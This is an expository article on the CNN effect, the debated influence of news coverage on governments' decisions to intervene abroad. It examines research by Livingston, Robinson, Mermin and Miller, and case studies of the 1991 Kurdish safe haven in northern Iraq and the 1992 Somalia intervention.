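# The CNN effect and its limits: what media coverage can do to make governments act on warnings

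## The claim that television makes governments intervene, and how it is tested

The CNN effect is the claimed power of news coverage, especially live television, to change what a government does abroad. It is named after Cable News Network, the American channel that reported live from Baghdad during the 1991 Gulf War, but the phrase usually refers to Western news media in general. The best-known version of the claim is about humanitarian intervention, the use of military force in another country with the stated aim of protecting or feeding its people. It holds that when audiences see starving or fleeing civilians, politicians send soldiers or aircraft because they worry about how those audiences will react.

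Political scientists have argued since the early 1990s over whether television coverage ever makes governments intervene. The wider question is how far public attention can make a government act on a danger its officials would otherwise leave alone. People now ask this about warnings of genocide, about natural disasters and, since 2023, about fast progress in artificial intelligence.

### Where the idea came from

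People accused newspapers of starting wars long before television existed. In *Clarifying the CNN Effect*, Steven Livingston (1997) recalls that the New York papers of William Randolph Hearst and Joseph Pulitzer may have created the climate for the American war with Spain in 1898. He argues that the 1990s were different because television could broadcast live from anywhere on Earth and the end of the Cold War had left the United States without an evident rationale for its foreign policy. In *The CNN effect*, a review of the early research, Piers Robinson (1999) adds that many observers believed anti-communism had bound reporters and policymakers together. Without it, reporters seemed freer to choose their own stories and criticise American policy.

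The Gulf War hardly supported the idea. The American military kept reporters in escorted groups, and just before the ground offensive only 25 to 30 of these reporters were covering eight divisions near the Kuwaiti border. Two later interventions made the idea famous. In the spring of 1991 Western states set up a protected zone for Kurdish refugees in northern Iraq while television showed their flight, and in December 1992 American troops landed in Somalia during a famine.

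Some very senior people thought it obvious that television was driving policy. George Kennan, the retired diplomat who had framed the American policy of containing the Soviet Union, wrote in the *New York Times* in September 1993 that coverage of suffering Somalis had taken the place of the normal channels of policy and led to an ill-considered intervention. Livingston quotes a complaint by James Baker, Secretary of State under George H. W. Bush, that "all too often, television is what determines what is a crisis." Diplomats still repeat a remark by Boutros Boutros-Ghali, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, that CNN was the sixteenth member of the fifteen-member Security Council.

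Aid workers and their allies drew the opposite conclusion from the same story. They had discussed the power of pictures since the Ethiopian famine of 1984. Where Kennan saw an intrusion, they saw a wider public joining a debate that a few officials used to control, and they wanted more of it. Robinson noticed that both camps assumed the media could drive policy and that hardly anyone on either side had checked. Their agreement probably did not confirm the claim, because both were reasoning from the same two interventions, in which troops had followed pictures. A large effect was also useful to both camps, since it gave the critics something to blame for Somalia and the aid agencies a way to press governments to act.

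### Three effects and eight kinds of operation

Livingston thought that the debate was going badly because people used one phrase for several different things. He separated three.

The first is the accelerant effect, in which coverage shortens the time officials have to take a position. Baker said that live television pushed policymakers to take a position without time to reflect. Marlin Fitzwater, Bush's press secretary, said that in most crises the White House now virtually cut out the State Department's desk officers, because their reports arrived after the basic decisions had been made. Fast broadcasting can also help. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy had six days to deliberate in private, more than later presidents might get, but a coded message between Moscow and Washington took six to eight hours to send and translate. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev,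 was so afraid of an American attack during that delay that he broadcast his final message over Radio Moscow. Kennedy and his advisers listened as a CBS correspondent translated it live.

In the impediment effect, coverage makes an existing policy harder to continue. It can do this by showing casualties or by revealing secrets. General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1991, doubted that showing casualties would always have this effect. He thought that if Americans believed in the cause, pictures of dead soldiers might just make them "madder". As an example of revealing secrets, an American network once reported live on an artillery duel between the 82nd Airborne Division and the Iraqis. The report could have revealed that the division had moved far to the west, but Iraqi intelligence failed to use it.

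The effect that worried Kennan was agenda-setting. Coverage moves a problem up senior officials' list of priorities, so that the president deals with something mid-level staff would otherwise have handled as routine.

Which of these to expect depends, for Livingston, on what the troops are for. He went through eight kinds of operation:

| Operation | Aim | Effect Livingston thought likely |
|---|---|---|
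| Conventional war | Destroy an enemy's ability to fight | Accelerant; impediment, through casualties and lost secrecy |
| Strategic deterrence | Preserve the status quo over years, as in Korea | Little in calm periods; accelerant in unstable ones |
| Tactical deterrence | Meet a sudden challenge, as off Taiwan in 1996 | All three, not necessarily harmful |
| Special operations | Hostage rescue, counter-terrorism | Impediment, through lost secrecy |
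| Peacemaking | Impose a political settlement by force | Impediment, through casualties and lost secrecy |
| Peacekeeping | Support a settlement the parties accept | Impediment, mostly through casualties |
| Imposed humanitarian operation | Deliver aid by force | Impediment, mostly through casualties |
| Consensual humanitarian operation | Deliver aid with local consent | None likely |

Livingston lists agenda-setting, the effect the whole public dispute was about, only under tactical deterrence. He wrote that media content alone was unlikely to bring about an imposed humanitarian operation, but that the possibility could not be ruled out.

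Livingston had several reasons for his doubt. Most American relief work went ahead with no cameras present. When a famous intervention did follow famous pictures, he usually found a strategic motive as well. And from May 1994, a presidential directive put strict conditions on the use of American forces for relief missions. He also counted how five American news organisations covered the thirteen worst humanitarian emergencies between January 1995 and May 1996, and found that coverage did not match need. Bosnia had 3.7 million of the nearly 30 million people at risk, but it received 46 per cent of the relevant mentions in the *New York Times* and 67 per cent of those on CNN. Tajikistan, with a million at risk, received less than one per cent in each. Livingston argued that coverage typically follows official action and the presence of American troops, and Bosnia had both.

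The bottom row of the table lists "none likely" for the cheapest operation. But a later overview by Robinson, E-International Relations' *Media as a Driving Force in International Politics*, credits Livingston with the point that cheap and politically safe operations are *more* open to media pressure than dangerous ones. The two claims are consistent only if the table mostly describes how coverage affects an operation already under way, where a peaceful food delivery gives reporters little to show, and the point in Robinson's overview describes the decision to start one.

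### The opposite view: governments shape the news

Foreign-policy commentators worried that television was steering presidents, but much media scholarship held that the influence ran the other way. The best-known work to take this view is Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky's *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), which argues that the major media serve chiefly to mobilise support for what dominant elites already want. Robinson (2001), in *Theorizing the Influence of Media on World Politics*, divides this literature into two versions that differ in an important way.

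In the executive version, news follows the line of the administration in office. For example, Robert Entman compared American media coverage of two passenger jets that were shot down, a Korean one by the Soviet Union in 1983 and an Iranian one by the United States in 1988. Both shootdowns were military mistakes that killed many civilians. Entman found that the media treated the first as a moral outrage and the second as a technical failure, which suited the administration in each case.

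The elite version includes Congress and other powerful people as well as the executive. In a study of Vietnam reporting, Daniel Hallin described spheres of consensus, legitimate controversy and deviance, and argued that journalists seldom enter the sphere of deviance. Lance Bennett named the mechanism indexing, meaning that journalists tend to keep the views they report within the range of debate among officials. They do this largely out of professional habit, because disputes in Washington are news and officials know about them. Later studies by Jonathan Mermin and by John Zaller and Dennis Chiu found the same pattern across decades of American crises.

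According to the indexing hypothesis, critical coverage of a president appears when officials disagree. Robinson points out that Bennett and the others trace reporters' criticism to officials but then treat the media as passive, although a story's source does not determine its effect. A senator's complaint broadcast to forty million homes may affect a White House in a way that the same complaint, made in a committee room, would not.

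Robinson applied this to Vietnam, where two scholars seemed to contradict each other. Hallin found that hostile coverage came only after part of the Washington elite had turned against the war. The historian David Culbert collected testimony from people who insisted that particular broadcasts had moved them, including the film of a South Vietnamese general shooting a prisoner in the street in early 1968. Lyndon Johnson's counsel thought that a pessimistic special by the CBS newsman Walter Cronkite had a huge impact on the president. Robinson argues that both scholars can be right, because the coverage first reflected the split in the elite and then took a side. In Hallin's own figures for the weeks of the Tet offensive, the communist attack on South Vietnam's cities, television quoted the administration's critics twice as often as its supporters. Robinson calls the case speculative, which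 is fair, since nobody had coded the coverage for this purpose.

### Strong and weak effects, and the timing test

Robinson (2001), in *Operation Restore Hope and the Illusion of a News Media Driven Intervention*, distinguishes strong from weak media effects on policymakers. A strong effect occurs when coverage is so heavy and critical that leaders feel they must act or suffer political damage. Coverage has a weak effect when it inclines a policymaker towards acting without creating political pressure. He takes the idea of a weak effect from Steven Livingston and John Riley, who suggested in a 1999 conference paper on the 1996 decision to intervene in eastern Zaire that a few scattered reports might affect an official personally.

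Robinson doubts that the weak effect explains wars. He argues that a handful of stories on the back pages will do little to overcome the bureaucratic and political constraints on any large decision, though he makes an exception for single shocking events that immediately dominate the news. The argument is sensible, but it isn't an empirical finding, and it seems weakest for a president, who faces fewer of those constraints than anyone else. The weak effect is also hard to refute, because almost every crisis gets a handful of stories and a policymaker could always have seen one.

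The strong effect, by contrast, can be checked against news archives, because if heavy coverage forced a decision, the coverage must have come first. Livingston and Todd Eachus applied this timing test to Somalia. They plotted the daily number of television stories against a dated list of official actions and found that most of the stories came after the actions.

A failed timing test is strong evidence against a strong effect, but a passed one is much weaker evidence for it, because many other things happen in the week before a government decides. The result can also depend on which decision the researcher dates. Governments often announce an airlift in one month and troops in another, so coverage that followed the first announcement may come well before the second.

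### Robinson's model, step by step

By the mid-1990s, interview studies had produced a lot of testimony but little clarity. Robinson complained that one of the better studies, by the journalist Warren Strobel, described the media's influence as strong and its role as only supplementary on the same page. The interviews did agree that television's influence depends on whether a government has a clear policy. Kofi Annan, later the UN Secretary-General, had told the journalist Nik Gowing that television has little impact on governments with a clear policy, but that governments without one must do something or face a public relations disaster. Robinson built his policy–media interaction model on that remark and others like it. *The News Media and Intervention* (Robinson, 2000) sets out how he applied the model.

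For American decisions, he first counts the articles per day and front-page appearances in the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*, and the minutes of airtime on the CBS evening news. Coverage is extensive when a story stays on the front pages and at the top of the television news for several days. The counts must stop at the decision, because later stories cannot have caused it.

Robinson next looks at framing, the features of a report that encourage one understanding of events over another. Empathy framing invites the audience to identify with victims, while distance framing discourages this. Western reporters in Liberia in the 1990s, for example, produced what one research team called bizarre documentary-style coverage from the "Heart of Darkness", which gave viewers no reason to write to a congressman. Reports may also support the government or criticise it, and they can criticise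 implicitly by setting a refugee's faith in Western leaders beside those leaders' evasions. To identify the framing, Robinson looks at the words journalists attach to victims and to policy, and he counts phrases such as "doing too little too late" as critical.

Policy certainty is the degree to which a government has a settled line on an issue and is united behind it. Robinson defines it by agreement and coordination within the executive, among the president, a small circle of advisers and the departments. Borrowing from the political scientist Alexander George, he lists three ways a government can lack it. It may have no policy, perhaps because the crisis is new, it may have a compromise that leaves the goal or the means unclear, or it may have a policy on paper while the struggle over it continues. The definition leaves out Congress, so a government can be certain of its policy while the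 Senate is in uproar, and can therefore still face savage coverage.

The model predicts that coverage will influence policy when policy is uncertain and coverage is extensive, critical and empathetic. Robinson gives three reasons. Critical stories strengthen the officials who already wanted a change, ministers without a policy improvise one to stop the bad press, and press officers cannot answer criticism when the government has no position to defend. When policy is certain, the model predicts that the same coverage will fail and that officials will put their effort into promoting the policy they have. When the government has already decided to intervene for its own reasons, coverage should increase after the decision and mostly support it. Thin or distancing coverage should add little pressure, even when policy is uncertain.

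Last, he compares the result with other accounts of the decision, such as memoirs and histories. If they conflict with it, the inference is much weaker.

In an invented case, militias besiege the town of Orsk-on-the-Lake, in a country that a distant power has ignored for years. For ten days the distant power's two leading newspapers run one short item every other day. On day 11 a shell hits the town's hospital. The papers now print seven articles a day between them, the evening news leads with the town for five nights, and reporters name children caught in the siege and ask why the government is doing nothing. The foreign minister wants air strikes, but the defence minister does not. The prime minister gives three different answers in a week, then orders strikes on day 18.

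All the conditions hold, so the model suggests that the coverage influenced the decision. If the cabinet papers, when released, show that the strikes were approved on day 9, the timing test fails and the coverage does not explain the decision, although it may have made it easier to win support for the strikes. If the cabinet had instead unanimously ruled out force on day 3 and repeated this daily, the same five nights of television should lead to more briefings on the dangers of bombing, but no strikes. If the cabinet were divided but the reports presented the conflict as one between two clans who had been killing each other since the Middle Ages, the prime minister would, under the model, have little reason to act.

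Robinson applied the procedure to real crises and found critical, empathetic coverage both in Bosnia in 1995, where policy changed, and on the question of ground troops in Kosovo in 1999, where it did not. The cases differed in how certain the government was about its policy, and he concluded that this certainty had a stronger effect than the coverage.

### Why causation is hard to show

One way to test the claim is to ask leaders why they acted. In 1999 George H. W. Bush said that he had sent troops to Somalia after he and his wife watched starving children on television and he told his defence chiefs that he could not watch any more. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, told an interviewer that the administration had been "quite cynical about media's impact" and that its fundamental motive in northern Iraq had been the worries of Turkey, an ally. The two accounts do not strictly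 contradict each other, because they concern different crises. But each man may prefer to remember the motive that flatters him, compassion for Bush and strategy for Scowcroft. Recollections can show at most that a motive was present, not that the decision would have been different without it.

Leaders can also respond to coverage they expect. If a minister acts because she fears future coverage, her decision will come before the coverage and, under the timing test, will count as evidence against the CNN effect. Anticipation can also hold a government back. Robinson's overview for E-International Relations describes how the fear of casualties, the "body-bag effect", limits pressure to send ground troops. A leader who sends troops in response to pictures of refugees may later face coverage of those troops' deaths. Counting stories can't detect either kind of anticipation; only private records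 can, and these usually stay closed for decades.

Officials sometimes produce the coverage themselves, to influence the public or other officials. In 1990 the Bush administration and its allies at the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton spread emotionally powerful but factually unsound stories about Iraqi soldiers taking Kuwaiti babies out of incubators, in support of a policy that already existed. Livingston and Eachus found that in the Somali case, relief officials and their allies in Congress and the State Department used the press to get the White House's attention. They concluded that this was no CNN effect, since officials and not journalists had set the agenda. Robinson replied that their conclusion answers Kennan's question about who is in control, but not the aid agencies' question about whether coverage brings help, which matters more to them than who prompted it. If the CNN effect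 means that coverage changes what a government does, then planted coverage that changes a president's mind counts, though it doesn't support the idea that journalists run foreign policy.

None of these methods fully separates the effect of coverage from the effect of the event being covered. A massacre generates headlines, but it also alarms generals, allies and diplomats who learn of it from cables rather than television. If policy then changes, the massacre may have caused both the coverage and the change. Robinson's model is vulnerable to this problem because coverage is often most extensive, and policy least settled, just after something terrible has happened.

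### Is certainty read back from the outcome?

A more damaging criticism of the model is that a researcher may judge how certain a policy was from what the government did, calling it uncertain if the government gave way and certain if it stood firm. The model would then be true by definition and could not explain why governments change their minds.

The reply is that there is separate evidence of how certain a government was about its policy, and much of it predates the outcome. In the case of Vietnam, for example, civilian analysts in the Pentagon were arguing by the autumn of 1967 that North Vietnam could sustain its losses indefinitely, while generals wanted more military pressure. That disagreement is documented from before the Tet offensive and the film of the execution, so a historian could have coded American policy as uncertain without knowing what Johnson would do next. The cross-check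 against independent accounts serves the same purpose. Robinson's procedure could also produce results he did not expect, which counts in his favour. He picked Somalia as an easy case for media influence and Bosnia as a hard one, but the results were the reverse.

The reply works less well for governments that refuse to act. In those cases, the evidence of certainty is mostly officials repeating that they will not change course, which is nearly the same as the outcome it is supposed to explain. Officials may also sound firm in public while having doubts in private, since a large part of a press officer's job is to make the government look certain. A cleaner test would have one person code certainty from documents dated before the coverage peaked, without knowing the result, and another code the outcome.

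Robinson published his test in *The Policy-Media Interaction Model* (2000), which describes it as a "plausibility probe", a trial to see whether the model deserved a wider study. The Israeli communication scholar Eytan Gilboa reviewed the whole field in 2005 and concluded that researchers had still not produced enough evidence to validate the CNN effect, and that many of them had exaggerated it.

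## Northern Iraq 1991: Kurdish refugees on television and the safe haven

A ceasefire stopped the Gulf War on 28 February 1991, and within days Iraqis were fighting their own government. Shi'ites rebelled in the south, and Independent Labour Publications' *Safe Haven* (2021) dates the Kurdish rising in the north to 5 March. President Bush and the British prime minister, John Major, had both called for Saddam Hussein's removal, but the United States and Britain did not intervene as his army crushed both risings.

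About 1.5 million people fled in March and April, according to MERIP's *The False Promise of Operation Provide Comfort* (1992). Many went east to Iran. Others climbed towards Turkey, which would not admit them, and over half a million were stuck on the mountainous border in cold, rain and mud. But Turkey let Western journalists into the area, according to Kurdistan 24's *The Kurdish Exodus*, and their pictures appeared around the world. Donald Goff, an American colonel, cites reports of 2,000 deaths a day in *Building Coalitions For Humanitarian Operations* (1992), while Kurdistan Chronicle's *Decisive Action* gives 500 to 1,000.

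### Eleven days in April

On 5 April Bush ordered the air force to drop food, blankets and clothing to the refugees. The Institute for Palestine Studies' chronology entry *Friday, April 5, 1991* (1991) describes him as "under intense pressure" at the time. The UN Security Council condemned the repression the same day in Resolution 688, by ten votes to three. But Bush said, "I have no intention of putting American troops into this situation" (Los Angeles Times, *U. S. to Airdrop Food, Supplies to Kurdish Refugees, Bush Says*). His defence secretary, Dick Cheney, warned of a "quagmire" in an interview that the Los Angeles Times (1991) quoted on 8 April.

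That day Major persuaded the European Community to support a safe haven for the Kurds inside Iraq. The US government was unenthusiastic. When a reporter asked Bush on 11 April whether he supported the idea, he replied only that they were at a photo opportunity, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters* (1991). The next day British radio carried an LBC/IRN report listed in the archive as *US rejects Major's Kurds proposal* (1991). On 13 April Bush still said he did not want American forces "shoved into a civil war", according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Saturday, April 13, 1991* (1991).

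Three days later he agreed to send troops. American, British and French forces would build and guard camps in northern Iraq so that the refugees could come down from the mountains. This expanded Operation Provide Comfort, the relief effort already under way. The announcement surprised even the American military planners in the region. One American official in Turkey told the *Los Angeles Times* of 18 April 1991 that it was like the start of the war, with somebody phoning in the middle of the night to say "Turn on CNN". On 19 April, according to the Marine Corps Association's *Operation Provide Comfort*, the allied command told an Iraqi delegation that coalition forces would enter the next day and did not intend to fight.

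The intervention involved three decisions: to drop supplies, to propose a safe haven, and to send American ground troops. An explanation of one doesn't necessarily explain the others, and much of the disagreement about this case comes from treating them as a single decision.

### Shaw's study of British television

The best evidence for a CNN effect in northern Iraq comes from Britain. The sociologist Martin Shaw studied coverage on the two main British television news channels in March and April 1991 and summarises the results in *Crystallizations of media in the global revolution* (2000). He argues that the shocking pictures had political force because reporters on the spot could explain them with authority and because newsreaders and voiceovers fitted them into the same narrative for weeks. He rejects the popular story that the pictures were enough on their own.

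Television news presented Western leaders as responsible for the Kurds' suffering. Bush and Major had called for Saddam's removal, then shown indifference to the people who attempted it. Bulletins repeatedly showed refugees who still believed in Western leaders alongside those leaders' evasions. Shaw, quoted by Robinson, says this created a political challenge that "it became impossible for them to ignore". He regards the coverage as a campaign, although no newsreader delivered an editorial. The newspapers, crucially the tabloids, reinforced it in the final weeks before Major and then Bush changed course.

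Shaw also argues that journalists behaved this way because the military had managed them closely during the war, and some took the first chance to reassert their independence. His findings on the Shi'ite revolt in the south give this some support. Western crews could get almost no film of that revolt, and it received much less coverage than the Kurdish one. Yet television news kept reporting the revolt while governments preferred to look away, and among the newspapers only the liberal broadsheets were as consistent. This counts against the view that reporters simply follow the government's lead.

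The study measured what viewers were told and when the criticism grew, but did not examine how the British or American government reached its decisions. Robinson objects that Shaw therefore gives the media a privileged role while ignoring other possible motives. The objection is serious because passing the timing test does not rule out those motives.

Shaw answers that he never claimed coverage was the only cause. He adds that the timing of the British turnaround fits the growth in coverage, that Major explained the new policy in humanitarian terms that matched the news bulletins, and that governments seeking re-election can't ignore a sustained campaign against them. The timing is his best point. A government would probably give a humanitarian explanation whatever its motives, and the point about elections applies to many campaigns, including failed ones, so it can't explain why this one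 succeeded.

### Turkey's refusal

The rival account starts with Turkey's border. Turkey, a NATO member, had been one of America's most useful allies against Iraq, closing Iraq's oil pipelines and letting American bombers fly from its base at Incirlik. It was also fighting Kurdish separatist guerrillas in the region where the refugees were arriving. President Turgut Özal wanted the refugees to leave. Montalbano and Pope's interview with him that May was headlined "Turgut Ozal: The Kurds Must Go to Their Own Places".

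Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, later gave Turkey as the main reason for the operation. Livingston reports that Scowcroft said he did not know how the United States would have responded to "just television pictures" if Turkey had not been involved. James Baker, the Secretary of State, said that once the refugees had entered Turkey, it was important to get them back to Iraq. He also acknowledged that the policy in March had been to stay out of the rebellions regardless of the television pictures. Livingston concludes that the United States resettled the Kurds because Turkey needed this for its own stability and the region's.

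This explanation accounts well for the form the intervention took. The allies built camps inside Iraq, although relief camps in Turkey would have been enough to end the terrible pictures. They needed soldiers there because the frightened refugees would not return on the strength of Saddam's promises. The White House's declassified *Telephone Conversation with Prime Minister John Major of England* (1991) records this reasoning in a call between Bush and Major on 16 April. Bush said that Özal thought he could keep 40,000 to 50,000 refugees, but that another 240,000 to 400,000 had to get down to flat ground. He had concluded that this required troops on the ground, mainly to reassure the Kurds.

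Comparing the Kurds on the Turkish border with other Iraqis in danger can't separate the effect of television from the effect of Turkey's demands. The Shi'ites in the south got little coverage and no safe haven, but they also had no neighbouring American ally demanding their return. The Kurds who fled to Iran raise the same difficulty. Britain flew 80 tonnes of supplies to Iran in one week, and the Commons statement of 17 April in Hansard (1991) called a much larger international effort there "essential and urgent", but the troops went to the Turkish side. Turkey was the American ally, and the famous pictures also came from there.

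### Whether to believe the officials

Scowcroft and Baker may both have preferred to remember acting on strategy rather than under pressure from the evening news. Baker was also selective about television's influence, since he thought it had left the Clinton administration looking for something to do about Bosnia but had not moved his own.

Officials' accounts at the time were more mixed. The *Los Angeles Times* of 17 April 1991 reported that Bush's policy had crumbled under two pressures, Özal's pleas and White House concern about nonstop television pictures of starving children and growing criticism of the president. Both also came up in a private call between Bush and Major the day before. Major opened by saying there had been "a fair amount of fuss" in Britain, and Bush asked what people wanted Major to do that was not already being done. Towards the end Bush complained that he was "catching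 a hell of a lot of grief" from critics who had no answers.

The criticism had reached Bush, and it was unpleasant. The record does not show that it changed his mind, and his remark about critics without answers is slight evidence against the idea that they had pushed him towards sending troops. Most of the conversation about what to do concerned refugee numbers, security and the UN. The White House's *Telcon with President Ozal of Turkey on April 16, 1991* (1991) records a second call that afternoon, in which Bush told Özal that he had shared his sense of urgency once Özal described how distressing the situation was, though some of that was presumably courtesy.

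Still, Scowcroft's denial is narrower than it sounds. He said he did not know what America would have done with only the pictures, which leaves open whether it would have done the same thing, on the same day, if Turkey had been its only reason to act. America's inaction in March also doesn't prove that the pictures had no effect in April. By then the rising had failed, news bulletins had been blaming Western leaders for weeks, and sending help no longer meant joining a rebellion.

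Some of the pressure also originated with politicians, whose attacks the press reported. According to the Los Angeles Times report *U.S. Admits It Underestimated Threat to Kurds*, Tom Lantos, who chaired the Congressional Human Rights Caucus, said that the administration had failed. Major told Bush that his predecessor, Margaret Thatcher, was causing him grief "semi-publicly".

### Measuring pressure apart from coverage

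Derek Miller argued in *Media Pressure on Foreign Policy* (2007) that researchers had been using the word "pressure" without defining it. Counting stories doesn't measure pressure, because a long report on conditions in the mountains may contain no criticism of anyone in office. For Miller, coverage becomes pressure when it threatens a leader's reputation, because a leader whose reputation suffers may lose the coalition he needs to govern.

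He tested this on the decisions of 1991. He read every story containing the word "Iraq" in two American and two British newspapers between 1 March and 2 June, coded 16,607 paragraphs, and then went through them all again to separate pressure from mere coverage. He also coded about 720 minutes of American television news. To check which kinds of statement the White House treated as pressure, he examined all 2,719 questions that journalists asked at its press briefings. Of these, 636 concerned the crisis, and about a third of those, 218, counted as pressure. For Britain he used the Labour opposition's speeches in the House of Commons as a rough equivalent.

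Miller found that media pressure was dropping before ground troops were deployed. This counts against the simplest version of the CNN effect, in which criticism mounts until the president gives way, but it doesn't rule out an earlier influence. Pressure may have fallen because the airdrops and Major's proposal had answered some critics. A leader may also choose a policy while criticism is at its height and then take days to organise it.

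In a student essay for E-International Relations, *Is it correct to announce the decline and fall of the CNN effect?*, Daniel Hardwick writes that Miller also holds that Turkey's needs mattered more than the refugees themselves and that American aims never changed. The second claim is only loosely true. Washington may have wanted the Kurds back in Iraq throughout, but it refused to send troops for that purpose on 5 April and agreed to on 16 April.

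Miller could not measure British television as he measured American television, because the BBC had no public archive of news transcripts. Shaw studied British television, so Miller's results weaken the claim that the media forced the United States to send troops into Iraq much more than they weaken Shaw's claim about Major.

### Motive and timing

Robinson distinguishes between an underlying cause, which gives a government its reason to act, and an immediate cause, which explains why it acts when it does. He introduced the distinction while criticising a book by Larry Minear, Colin Scott and Thomas Weiss, who argued that media pressure built on a sense that the West owed the Kurds something but left it unclear how much the media mattered. Robinson suggested that the obligation could be the underlying cause and media pressure the immediate one.

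Turkey's refusal is a plausible underlying cause of the American decision. It supplied a motive that would have existed without cameras, and the coverage made delay embarrassing. But there is little evidence that television determined the date. Bush was still resisting on 13 April, despite the pictures and the Turkish problem. Three days later, the most recent event he mentioned to Major was a conversation with Özal the day before. Pressure from the news could explain the rushed announcement, but an anxious ally and the deaths of refugees in the mountains could explain it equally well.

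Britain looks different because it had no comparable responsibility for Turkey's border, Major moved first, and he made his proposal when criticism on British television was near its peak. Coverage probably had a substantial effect on that proposal, though no one has shown this from the cabinet's papers. Through that proposal, British television may also have affected the plan Bush adopted, even though Turkey gave him his main reason for adopting one. Bush told Major that he wanted to build on the British "safehaven idea", and Shaw thinks that the British change in policy appeared to influence the American one.

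The risks had also fallen by the time Bush agreed. American aircraft were already operating from southern Turkey, Iraq had mostly respected a warning to keep its forces away from the refugees, and Bush told Major that he did not expect Saddam to interfere with the camps. Shaw himself calls the crisis an almost unique combination of circumstances, because Western armies and reporters were already heavily committed in Iraq and broadcasters could link the victims so directly to the leaders they blamed.

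## Somalia 1992–1993: what coverage did before the troops went in and before they left

Turkey's demands gave the United States a reason to act in northern Iraq regardless of television coverage. No ally was making similar demands over Somalia, which became the standard example of a government sending troops because of television pictures.

Somalia's dictator, Mohammed Siad Barre, fled the capital, Mogadishu, in January 1991, and the clans that had overthrown him then fought one another for power. The fighting coincided with a severe drought, and famine followed. By 1992 some 300,000 people had died and another 1.5 million faced starvation, according to Graybill's *CNN Made Me Do (Not Do) It* (2004). Armed gangs seized much of the food that relief agencies sent.

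On 14 August 1992 President George H. W. Bush's White House announced that American aircraft would fly food to Somalia. On 25 November Bush decided to send troops to protect the deliveries, and the first of about 28,000 landed on 9 December. Coverage might have influenced one of these decisions and not the other.

### Before and after the airlift

Livingston and Eachus's timing test, published in 1995, covered the broadcast networks and CNN from late July to December 1992. Their charts, which Livingston later reprinted, show network coverage rising about fivefold almost overnight after the announcement of 14 August. CNN had shown little or nothing about Somalia in the weeks before the announcement. An NBC executive said the network would cover Somalia more because the relief effort was growing.

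Livingston goes too far in writing that it is difficult to conceive how the media could have caused American policy in Somalia, because the charts behind that claim begin on 20 July and the coverage began earlier. Graybill notes that CNN broadcast eight reports in two weeks in May, presenting the famine as a disaster the United States could and should act on. Strobel (1996), in *The CNN Effect*, counts 15 reports on the three networks before the August decision. So few reports were unlikely to alarm a president, but an official or a senator could have seen one and started asking questions.

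Jonathan Mermin (1997) compared the timing of stories on ABC, CBS and NBC with events in Washington to find out why those early reports appeared when they did. Three full stories with grim predictions of how many people would starve ran between January and early March. Mermin thought they came too long before the airlift to explain it. Three more full stories, with film of starving children, ran on 22 July, 31 July and 13 August.

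On 22 July Nancy Kassebaum, a Republican senator just back from Somalia, told a House committee that the UN should send a security force. ABC's story ran that evening. CBS's story on 31 July came four days after Bush's press secretary called for urgent international attention to Somalia. By 13 August both houses of Congress had passed resolutions on the famine, the UN had announced that it would send 500 troops, and Bill Clinton, Bush's opponent in the coming election, had called the famine an important foreign policy issue. ABC's second story ran that day, a day before the White House announced the airlift, but Livingston and Eachus found that Bush had already approved it at a meeting on 12 August.

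Mermin concludes that the networks followed an agenda set in Washington and didn't present the famine as something America could fix until politicians had described it that way. This is what the indexing hypothesis predicts. The networks weren't necessarily following the White House, since Kassebaum was criticising the policy of a president from her own party. Mermin also allows that CNN's reports in May may have had some influence on Kassebaum and Paul Simon, the Democrat who joined her campaign. If so, part of the agenda the networks followed in July had come from television.

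### The officials who wanted cameras

Government officials helped bring about some of the coverage. Andrew Natsios, an assistant administrator of the US Agency for International Development, gave interviews and held news conferences in Africa and Washington in early 1992. His agency had shipped about 12,000 tons of food to Somalia during 1991, but the press had shown almost no interest, and he wanted the White House to do more. He told Strobel that he had used the media "to drive policy". UN and Red Cross relief workers sometimes took reporters into Somalia with them.

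Kassebaum's trip was part of the same effort. CNAS's *Working Case Study* (2020), a think-tank history of Congress's part in the decision, reports that she travelled with James Kunder, head of the government's office for foreign disaster relief. She testified as soon as she returned and went on *The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour* the same evening. Lawrence Eagleburger, then deputy Secretary of State, recalled "intense pressure from a few key members" of Congress, although a relief operation did not have broad support there.

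Natsios has also said that people overstate the importance of the CNN effect. The two statements are compatible if he means that he and his allies, rather than journalists, set the agenda. But he would not have spent months courting reporters if he had thought coverage made no difference to the White House. Herman Cohen, the State Department's senior official for Africa, told Strobel that the process began with "government manipulating press" and ended with the press manipulating the government. Both men had an interest in presenting the campaign as a success, so their testimony is better evidence of what relief officials attempted than of what changed Bush's mind.

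Bush also learned about the famine from his own diplomats. Smith Hempstone, the American ambassador to Kenya, visited Somali refugees and described their condition in a cable that reached Washington in early July. Bush wrote in the margin that it was "very, very upsetting" and asked for more information. Television may have affected him the same way, but a written report was enough to move him.

Poole (2005), the official historian of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gives the pictures a bigger role. He writes in *The Effort to Save Somalia* that Bush decided on a leading American role in late July, as pictures of skeletal children shocked the public. Counts of television stories leave out magazine and newspaper photographs, so they may understate what the public saw. But Poole's date is about two weeks before the meeting on 12 August, so even less television coverage came early enough to have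 caused the decision.

### Before and after the troops

Coverage rose with the airlift and then fell sharply during the election campaign. When Bush decided to send troops, Somalia had been largely off the evening news for about two months.

| Period in 1992 | American policy | Coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the August decision | Food aid without an airlift | 15 reports on three networks | Strobel |
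| Mid-August to mid-September | Airlift prepared and begun | 55 minutes on three networks | Graybill |
| Mid-September to 8 November | Airlift in difficulty | 250 seconds on three networks | Graybill |
| Three weeks before 25 November | Officials debate sending troops | 0.8 articles a day in two newspapers; 3 min 30 s on CBS | Robinson |
| 25 November to 9 December | Troops approved and landed | 9 articles a day in two newspapers; 131 min 40 s on CBS | Robinson |

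The newspaper article counts combine the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. In the three weeks before the decision, Somalia reached their front pages only twice. CBS's evening news gave it about ten seconds a day before the decision and about nine minutes a day after it. After the decision, coverage kept rising with each official step. McSweeney's student dissertation, *The CNN Effect and Somalia* (2011), gives 5.5 newspaper articles a day up to 4 December, when Bush addressed the nation, and 15.2 a day over the next five days.

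These figures show that Somalia fails the timing test about as clearly as any case does. The press barely mentioned Somalia, so it can't have forced Bush to act by criticising him on its front pages for days.

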